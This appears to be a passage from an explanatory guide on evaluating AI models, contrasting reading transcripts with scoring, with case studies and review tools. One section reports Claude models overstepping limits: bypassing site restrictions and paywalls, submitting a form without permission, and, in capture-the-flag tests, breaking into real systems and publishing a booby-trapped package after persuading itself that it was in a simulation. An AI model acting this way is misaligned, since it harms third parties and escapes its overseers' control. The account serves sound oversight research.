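With only four passing attempts, METR could plausibly have seen no usable ones even if about half of all such attempts were usable. Its reviewers also didn't maintain the two projects, which have unusually strict standards. METR addressed some of these weaknesses in a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software issues that uses automatic tests to grade solutions.

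METR recruited four developers who maintain three of the projects in the benchmark. They reviewed 296 pull requests from five models on 95 issues, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68%. Reviewers disagree about details, and a project's standards may have changed since it accepted the original code. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate received an adjusted rate of 50%.

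Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass the tests.

Dividing by 0.68 is the same as the Rogan–Gladen correction with a true pass rate of 0.68 and a true fail rate of 1. This assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good code but never accept bad code. If they accepted one bad solution in ten, an observed acceptance rate of 34% would correspond to a real rate of about 41% rather than 50%. The gap between the tests and the maintainers could therefore be wider than METR's adjusted figure.

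The automatic grader rarely rejected good solutions, but it passed many that the maintainers would have turned down. Maintainers reviewed solutions that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found that the grader had rejected valid work on only one. CORE-Bench's grader had the opposite problem and rejected many correct answers, so a team can't assume that its grader errs in the same direction as someone else's.

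Reviewers' reasons also explained why the two scores changed by different amounts. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of solutions that maintainers would accept barely changed. The automatic score improved because many solutions that would once have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. Progress was therefore greater than the acceptance rate alone would suggest, but smaller than the test score alone would suggest.

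METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may have changed in size since. METR also uses the maintainers' judgement as the standard for the tests. This is reasonable because they have to maintain the code, but it left little chance of finding cases where the tests were right and a maintainer was wrong.

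### Different users, different winners

Users of a general coding assistant may have fewer standards in common than maintainers of a software project do, which makes it harder to say what a score should measure. Itzhak and colleagues studied this problem in *From Feelings to Metrics*. Of their 51 survey respondents, 82% had tested models informally, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When asked how they judged outputs, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their own work. The respondents were volunteers from social media, nearly all of them technical, so the percentages don't describe users in general.

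The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They used language models, which they had chosen by informal testing, to help extract examples of informal testing, then checked the examples by hand. From the survey and the comparisons, they concluded that informal testers personalise both the prompts they try and the standards they use to judge the replies. Because the researchers picked comparisons that included personal judgements, the collection is better evidence of how people test informally than of how often they do.

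They then built a system that imitates both kinds of personalisation. It turns a short description of a user, such as a student who is new to Python, into a list of preferences. A language model rewrites a benchmark problem as that user might put it, and two other models answer it. If only one answer passes the benchmark's tests, that answer wins. Otherwise, LLM judges compare the answers from the user's point of view on seven qualities, including clarity, tone and fit with the user's work.

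One original problem was to write a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit. The beginner's version also required readable code, a plain explanation before each block, a recap and some small experiments to try. The advanced developer's version required the finished code and a very brief note.

The table below gives the first model's win rate on 100 Python problems, with the original prompts and then with the personalised ones.

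| Models compared | Beginner | Intermediate | AI researcher | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B | 3% → 77% | 1% → 55% | 8% → 43% | 91% → 58% |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o | 9% → 94% | 16% → 77% | 63% → 97% | 88% → 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 3 4B | 48% → 93% | 53% → 90% | 48% → 97% | 66% → 70% |
| Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B | 54% → 54% | 62% → 67% | 53% → 62% | 38% → 54% |

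On the original prompts, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B 91% of the time by the advanced developer's standards but only 3% of the time by the beginner's. The prompts were the same for both, so the difference comes from the judging. Personalising the prompts reversed the beginner's result, but with neutral rewording GPT-5.1 still won only 6% of the time.

The researchers attribute the reversals to the models' default styles. GPT-5.1 tended to give short answers, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote more like a tutor, but GPT-5.1 could also behave like a tutor when the prompt asked for one. Some of these reversals may therefore be a reason to ask a model for the style you want before rejecting it for its style.

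The benchmark's own tests hardly distinguished the models. The researchers counted a comparison as a tie when both models solved the problem, and at least 93% of the comparisons between GPT-5.1 and its two rivals on the original prompts were ties. So almost all preferences on those prompts were about how the answers were written rather than whether the code worked.

These results don't show that informal testers choose the right model, because the judges are models and the four main users are invented. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B also judged comparisons that included their own answers. Without those votes, GPT-5.1's win rate for the advanced developer on personalised prompts falls from 58% to 40%, so the other model wins.

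Six graduate students also judged a tiny sample. They agreed with the LLM judges about 89% of the time on the original prompts but 50% of the time on the personalised ones, where they agreed with each other only 40% of the time. Some admitted to skimming the longer answers. The researchers rightly call these results inconclusive, but the reversals would reflect what people prefer only if people agreed with the judges on the personalised prompts.

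### Faults that people missed

In other cases, scoring revealed a problem that people had missed. In spring 2026, Anthropic looked into complaints that its coding assistant had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, including an instruction to keep replies short. The instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100.

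Anthropic had tested this instruction internally for several weeks without noticing a problem, and its usual evaluations showed no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions and measured the effect of each one with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models they tested, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

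People had little chance of noticing a drop of that size. If it means a fall from 80% to 77%, a team would need about 2,900 separate tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Anthropic doesn't report how many evaluations it ran, and with enough of them, one will show a drop by luck. Luck is less likely because both models showed the drop, though the two results may not be independent.

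The user complaints that started this investigation were more useful for the other two changes. Anthropic had reduced how much the model reasoned by default, after its own tests showed slightly worse results but much shorter waits. It learned from users that they didn't want this trade-off. The remaining change had a bug: the software was supposed to discard the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but it kept discarding it at every turn. The model became forgetful and repetitive, and neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problem at first. Staff were partly using a different version of the product, in which unrelated experiments hid the bug, so reading their own outputs was a poor check on what customers saw.

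A score can also miss a fault that the model partly repairs. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic, which wrote after three bugs that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A grader that checks only the final answer will pass a run in which the model made a mistake and corrected it, even though the user had to wait and may have watched it happen.

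People can miss a decline in a model because they compensate for it as they work. In the discussion thread *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, qwesr123 pointed to an independent tracker that showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% in a month on a coding benchmark. Another commenter had noticed only a very small decline and had started writing more detailed prompts to make up for it. This is just one person's account, but the mechanism is plausible. A fixed test avoids the problem because its prompts stay the same. Anyone who relies on their own impression of a product could check it by keeping a few old prompts and running them unchanged.

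### Complaints that measurement corrected

Scores also help check whether a shared impression is right. In autumn 2025, a growing number of people complained publicly that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had become worse. The team had seen no immediate evidence in its own use or in its main product figures, but it assigned some of its best engineers to investigate. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that they found no single large cause.

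| Possible cause | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Two months of changes to the prompt | Did not contribute to a decline |
| Web search | Did not contribute to a decline |
| New versions of the command-line program | No decline, and one update used about 10% fewer tokens |
| Older hardware | Slightly worse performance |
| Summarising long conversations to save space | Performance fell as the number of summaries in a session rose |

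Without these tests, the team could easily have undone two months of harmless prompt changes. The tests also gave the complaints some support by confirming that repeated summaries did damage and by identifying hardware that the team then removed.

Complaints about speed show why a team may need both methods. Users said that tasks were taking much longer, but the team's measurements showed that response times had improved. When engineers looked at some of the reported sessions, they saw the model retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits. The users and the measurements could both be right, because the system responded faster but the model sometimes took an inefficient route to finish a task, a problem the team would have dismissed if it had trusted only response times.

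The team also traced a much rarer fault, in which an answer switched language partway through a sentence, to a bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Someone reading 100 random sessions would have had at most a 22% chance of seeing it. Thousands of users will encounter such a fault much sooner than a small team will, but they need an easy way to report it. A recent improvement to Codex's reporting command let engineers follow a reported conversation through the whole system, down to the hardware it ran on.

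Tibo describes the company's investigation of its own product. An evaluation that finds no decline is evidence only about the kinds of task it contains. Even so, the team could rule out particular explanations, which it couldn't have done by reading complaints.

### Counting goblins

Reading and scoring worked together best on a minor fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. No evaluation score fell. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked the team to check for those too.

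The team then counted and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time. A few months later, staff and users noticed even more of these words in GPT-5.4.

This time, the team broke the count down by the personality that users had selected for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the data. Someone reading a handful of chats might have suspected this playful personality, but couldn't have measured the difference.

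That led the team to the reward used to train the Nerdy personality. The team compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, and in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward scored the outputs with those words higher. The words also became more common during training in samples without the Nerdy prompt, which suggests that the habit had spread from one personality to the model as a whole. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data.

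Someone still had to interpret the counts. When the team searched the training data for other creatures, it decided that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### Side by side

The table shows what each method is good for, based on these cases and the calculations in earlier sections. "Reading" includes careful reports from users.

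| Purpose | Reading | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Can reveal a fault nobody thought to test for, though readers may describe it vaguely | Finds faults only in what the test measures |
| Explanation | Transcripts often show where a run went wrong | Testing one change at a time can identify the cause |
| Frequency | Rough, and misleading without a random sample | Good if the inputs are representative and the grader is accurate |
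| Comparison of versions | Shows what changed and whether it matters, but misses small differences | Can detect small differences in the measured quality |
| Regression | People notice some declines and adapt to others | Strong for known behaviour, blind to the rest |
| Cost | Cheap to start, but costs nearly as much every time | Expensive to build, then cheap to repeat apart from maintenance |
| Reproducibility | Limited: maintainers accepted only 68% of code their projects had already merged | High for coded checks on saved outputs, lower for new runs and LLM judges |

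## How can people read thousands of outputs or very long transcripts?

The hundredth transcript takes nearly as long to read as the first, so reading becomes a problem as soon as a product has many users. Husain estimated that each of the leasing assistant's short conversations takes about 30 seconds to read. At that rate, 100 transcripts take 50 minutes and 10,000 take about two working weeks.

Agents make this worse because a single run can be as long as a short novel. *SearchAuditor* (2026) examines agents that search for information over many steps. Their failed runs averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens (the pieces of words that models process), which is very roughly 49,000 words and would take more than three hours to read at an ordinary speed. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 runs by coding agents, with more than 63,000 steps in total.

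People reading thousands of short outputs mostly need to see what the outputs have in common and which ones are odd, while people reading a long transcript need to find the step where the run went wrong. Software can help with both by selecting what the reader sees, but that selection can also hide faults.

### Marking what outputs share

Gero and colleagues extended ChainForge with an interface for reading tens to hundreds of outputs at once. It displays every output in full and colours the text to mark similarities and differences. Readers don't have to type a search term first, because many don't yet know what they are looking for.

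Suppose the invented email team runs its tool three times on the message about descaling a coffee machine:

- A: "Customer asks how to descale a coffee machine. The power cable gets hot."
- B: "Customer asks whether vinegar is safe. The power cable smells of burning."
- C: "Customer asks how to descale a coffee machine. They would like a quick reply."

*Exact Matches* highlights strings of words that outputs share. It finds the longest common string in each pair of outputs, cuts it at sentence boundaries and discards anything under three words. It then ranks the strings by length and by how many outputs contain them. It keeps at most 12, and never more than half the number of outputs, so here it would highlight only the opening sentence that A and C share.

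*Unique Words* highlights five words in each output that are frequent in that output and rare in the others. In B, these would include "vinegar", "smells" and "burning". These outputs are so short that five words make up most of the text.

*Positional Diction Clustering* (PDC) groups sentences that use similar words in a similar place. The program splits the outputs into sentences and scores each pair:

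word similarity = (words of X that appear in Y + words of Y that appear in X) / total words in X and Y

score = 1.5 × word similarity + position similarity

If the score is above 1.2, the program merges the two sentences' groups, but only if at least 70% of the sentences in the merged group would come from different outputs. This stops one repetitive output from filling a group. Here are the scores for some of the pairs, assuming position similarity is 1 for sentences in the same place and 0 for sentences at opposite ends.

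| Sentences | Word similarity | Position similarity | Score | Merge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of A, first of C | 1.00 | 1 | 2.50 | Yes |
| Second of A, second of B | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 | Yes |
| First of A, first of B | 0.29 | 1 | 1.43 | Yes |
| Second of A, second of C | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | No |
| First of A, second of C | 0.14 | 0 | 0.21 | No |

This leaves three groups: the opening sentences, the two sentences about the cable, and C's request for a quick reply, which is alone in its group. The *grid* view shows the outputs side by side and gives each group its own colour, so a reader can see at once that C lacks the colour for the cable. The *interleaved* view lists the sentences by group instead of by output. It greys out any word that repeats the one directly above it, so only "smells of burning" would stand out in B's sentence about the cable.

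The reader notices C's omission only because A and B mention the cable. If all three summaries had left it out, the colours would have matched. PDC compares outputs only with each other, so the reader still needs to check them against the email. It is also poorly suited to 300 summaries of 300 different emails, because those summaries are unlikely to share sentences.

The score also depends heavily on position. Two sentences in the same position need only about 13% word similarity to pass the threshold, so "The power cable gets hot" and "The power cable is not hot" would have the same colour.

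### What the interface improved

Gero and colleagues compared the interface with a plain list of outputs, which people could group by model or prompt and collapse. Each of the 24 graduate students in the study did two kinds of task with each interface.

In the first task, participants chose the best of nine rewritten emails and edited it. The new interface made no significant difference to how long they took or how willing they were to send the result, and they were split over which interface was easier. The researchers suspect the task was too easy, since nine short emails take only a few minutes to read.

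In the second, participants had up to ten minutes to list differences between 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4. They listed significantly more with the new interface, and most found it easier. They also spent longer on the task, an average of 9.7 minutes against 8.8, and people who spent longer tended to list more differences. Gero and colleagues suggest that the interface kept people engaged, which would be a benefit, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the extra time. The count also includes every difference people listed, whether or not it was real.

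Participants liked the grid with PDC best. One read faster by skipping the rest of a sentence once its colour showed that a similar one had already appeared. This works well for padding, but badly when a small difference in wording changes the meaning, as with the cable that is "not hot".

The researchers also ran eight case studies with people who brought their own work, from poetry to trademark law. In sessions of one to two hours, the participants looked at up to 100 outputs at a time. Several hesitated to look at so many until the facilitator suggested it. One of them, who was developing a prompt for journalistic feedback, then noticed that it failed once in 50 outputs. A failure would have broken the web application she was planning. At that rate, she would have had only about an 8% chance of seeing a failure if she had looked at four outputs.

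The same features worked well for some people and badly for others:

- A historian found that one model, Falcon 7B, repeated whole sentences, so the text without highlights led straight to the unusual answers. GPT-4's answers to the same prompt had far fewer matches.
- A writer's poems and stories varied so much that PDC highlighted nothing in the grid. For other people it highlighted so much that they couldn't tell the groups apart.
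- A participant working on trademark confusion needed to see sentences in context, which the interleaved view removes. Even after using the interface, she couldn't imagine reading more than 20 outputs at once.
- PDC divides text into sentences, so it couldn't handle outputs in a structured data format.

The case studies didn't compare the interface with another one, and an author was there to help, so they are better evidence of where the features fail than of how much they help. Nobody tested the interface on 1,000 outputs.

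### Splitting outputs into labelled fragments

PDC groups sentences by their wording, so it doesn't detect when differently worded sentences serve the same purpose. *EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to do this. Evalet takes a written criterion and a set of inputs and outputs. For each output, the model picks out the fragments that matter to the criterion, describes what each one does, and rates it as positive or negative with a reason. The output's score is the share of its fragments rated positive.

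In one Evalet example, a model explains T cells, a part of the immune system, to a young child and describes them "shooting their special microscopic guns". Evalet labels this phrase as personification when judging engagement, and as war imagery when judging suitability for the child's age. It then groups similar labels from all the outputs on a map. If the group for war imagery is large, the explanations rely on it too much.

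Evalet is mainly a tool for checking an LLM judge. Ten people who had worked on projects using language models tried it on 100 short horror stories and 100 advertisements. Each person worked on one set with Evalet and on the other with a version that gave every output a single score and explanation. That version also had a map and highlighted the relevant fragments, but didn't label or rate them separately. Both versions used the same evaluations.

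Participants had 15 minutes to list faults in the outputs and problems with the model's evaluations of them. A problem could be a judgement they disagreed with or an inconsistency, such as opposite ratings for two similar sentences.

| Average per person | Fragments | Whole outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Problems found in the evaluations | 3.40 | 2.30 |
| Faults found in the outputs | 2.70 | 3.60 |
| Times they opened an output to read it in detail | 20.9 | 33.9 |
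| Confidence that they could act on the faults (1 to 7) | 5.10 | 3.00 |

The paper reports that Evalet helped people identify 48% more problems with the evaluations, an average of 3.40 per person against 2.30, or about one more each. Kim and colleagues had no full list of the judge's errors, so we can't tell what share of them anyone found. The difference was statistically significant, but with ten people it could easily be much smaller or larger in practice.

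The second row matters more for finding out what is wrong with a product. People found slightly fewer faults in the outputs when they used the fragments, though that difference could be due to chance. They felt more able to fix the faults they did find, but nobody tested whether they could. Some participants also said they lost sight of the "bigger picture", such as whether a story was coherent.

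People given whole-output scores tended to distrust the explanations and read the outputs themselves. Kim and colleagues rightly treat this as a loss of efficiency, but these people found at least as many faults.

Evalet can also miss errors. In a separate test on passages where people had marked errors, it picked out 90% of the marked sentences, against 84% for a standard judge. About four in ten of the sentences it picked out contained no marked error, but a reader can see and dismiss those. The 10% it missed are more serious because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, a user can't detect them without going back to the outputs. Omissions are probably the worst case, because a summary that leaves out a burning smell contains no fragment about the smell for Evalet to label.

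### Having a model read transcripts first

Husain and Shankar's *Error Discovery Skill* (ai-evals-course, 2026) is a set of instructions for a coding agent. The user supplies a file of outputs or transcripts, and the agent studies the data, builds a web page for reviewing it, and groups the records to choose a varied sample. The user then reads and annotates the sample, staying in charge of the notes.

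As a person adds notes, the agent sorts them into a list of failure types with examples and checks earlier records for each new type, as Husain describes. It chooses what to show next by *active learning*, which means picking the examples that should be most informative given the labels so far. Husain reports no test of how accurately the agent sorts notes or recognises failure types in earlier records, so a user should check a sample of both. Because the agent doesn't select records at random, the user can't use the counts to estimate how common each failure is.

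Other tools leave more of the reading to a language model. Docent, from the non-profit lab Transluce, uses language models to summarise and group agent transcripts and to search them for behaviour that a user describes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, analyses the transcripts from its agent evaluations as well as the scores.

How much to trust a model's reading of transcripts depends on who checks it. Researchers who study agent failures now routinely have a model label transcripts, but how they check the labels varies considerably. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines whether agents recover from their own errors, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines where errors arise in a run.

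| Study | What the model did | Check on its work |
|---|---|---|
| *SearchAuditor* | Suggested a few places where the run might have gone wrong | One person checked every suggestion against the transcript and wrote all the labels |
| *When to Intervene?* | Drafted labels and flagged doubtful ones | Researchers checked every label, guided by the flags and by disagreements between models |
| *Failure as a Process* | Drafted labels with supporting evidence | Two people reviewed the complete run and decided every label |
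| *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* | Read each of 96 runs and labelled it | A program checked the format of each record |

A format check can't confirm that a label is right. All 96 records passed, and the model rated its confidence as low for only two, but these results are weak evidence of how many labels a person would have changed.

Checking every label that a model proposes catches false alarms but not the errors the model missed. To have a fair chance of finding those, someone has to read the whole run, so the model saves some writing but not much reading. *SearchAuditor* used model suggestions to reduce the reading, at the risk of missing such errors, because its researchers considered reading every run from end to end without guidance too slow. Its annotators could still place the decisive mistake at an earlier step than the model had suggested.

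The two reviewers in *Failure as a Process* agreed well, with a kappa between 0.78 and 0.94 depending on the label. But both started from the model's draft, which may explain some of their agreement. In *Prompting in the Dark*, people who saw a model's explanations agreed with each other more but were no more accurate. A fairer test would have a third person label some runs without seeing the draft.

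### What was in Anthropic's transcripts

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes behaviour that a score wouldn't normally record. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

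Anthropic judged that the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

Anthropic has described in detail how it found an earlier and more serious group of incidents, in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations while attempting capture-the-flag exercises. In these exercises, a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

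| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | The earliest known incident, which Anthropic found last |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic found first |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment |
| 23 July | Anthropic began reviewing its own transcripts |
| 24 July | Anthropic had identified three incidents |
| August | Anthropic found transcripts that its search had missed, and the January incident among them |

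The evidence went unnoticed in the transcripts for about three months in one case and seven in another. The first search took a day, but nobody had a reason to look until another company made its disclosure. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that the company and its evaluation partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

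The transcripts also recorded what the models concluded about their situation and what they did next, which a score for finding the flag would not show. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a booby-trapped software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. It published the package, and 15 real systems ran it.

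Some form of automatic search was the only realistic way to find these runs. The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, so a person would have had to read about 55,000 randomly chosen runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. However, the agent missed a set that also had internet access, which Anthropic discovered while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

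Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that it flagged. A person spending 30 seconds on each of those would have needed about 38 working years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

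Finding all four incidents again is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also already knew what these incidents looked like, and an unfamiliar kind might be harder to spot. The actions in October's report don't contradict the result, since Anthropic considers them much less severe, but readers couldn't have predicted them from September's conclusion.

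### Who chooses the categories?

The main objection to reading with a model's help is that the model sorts the material before the reader has formed their own categories. In Klein and his co-authors' terms, the reader inherits a frame, which affects what they notice next. If the model summarizes a long run by saying that the agent "struggled with authentication", the reader will look for authentication errors. They may never learn that the agent got in by using someone else's password, because the summary makes that sound like the same problem.

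A model's list of failure types is also tidy, which makes it easy to accept. One of Evalet's participants observed that people normally have to revise a criterion by evaluating outputs, and added, as praise, that "it seems like this is already doing all of that for us". But if criteria drift is partly how people learn what they want, a tool that reads the outputs for them may also keep them from learning it.

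The objection applies less to Gero's interface, which leaves every output on the screen and doesn't name its groups. But its colours still reflect a decision that similar wording matters, and a reader in a hurry will follow the colours.

But people's own first categories aren't necessarily better. The developer on the email team began by looking for summaries that went off topic and hardly found any. Several people who used Evalet said its labels showed them aspects of a criterion they hadn't considered. So although a model that suggests twenty categories may give a reader a bad way of looking at the outputs, it may also help them abandon one.

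A team can guard against the problem by having someone read perhaps 30 to 50 transcripts and write notes before seeing any summary or suggested label. Husain and Shankar's method also starts with open-ended notes and lists failure types afterwards, and their error-discovery tool follows the same order. The evidence that this order helps is indirect. Some EvalGen participants wished they had graded outputs before choosing criteria, and the dietitians in Szymanski's study thought of many new criteria once they had outputs to read. Neither study tested whether reading unaided first keeps a model's categories from influencing readers later.

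Unaided reading won't find an event as rare as one in 20,000, and a tool can miss faults, so the team also needs to sample the transcripts the tool did not flag. Suppose the tool is a model that flags 400 of 10,000 transcripts, and a person confirms a fault in 200 of them, then reads 300 random transcripts from the other 9,600. If none of the 300 has a fault, then by the rule of three the fault rate among the 9,600 could still be as high as about 1%, or 96 missed transcripts, so the model may have caught as few as 200 of 296 faulty transcripts (68%). If six of the 300 have a fault, the model probably missed about 192 and caught around half.

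The case for this kind of sampling is stronger, because the arithmetic holds for any tool, as long as the reader recognises the faults. Anthropic's fourth incident illustrates the need for sampling, since the first search had left out the transcripts that contained the incident. But if a fault is as rare as that one, 300 unflagged transcripts will almost certainly contain no examples, and the team will learn only that the tool isn't missing anything common.

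For rare faults, a team can plant known examples instead. It could edit 50 transcripts to include actions such as submitting a form without permission, mix them in with the rest, and count how many the model flags. If the model flags 45, it catches about 90% of faults like those. The edited transcripts have to be realistic, and they cover only faults that somebody has already thought of.

Nobody appears to have directly tested the central objection, that seeing a model's categories first makes readers miss faults that fit none of them. Researchers could give two groups the same 200 transcripts and the same amount of time. One group would read 30 unaided before seeing the categories, and the other would see them from the start. Independent readers would read all 200 in full to produce a reference list of faults. If the objection is right, the second group should find fewer of the faults outside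 the categories, even if it finds more faults overall.
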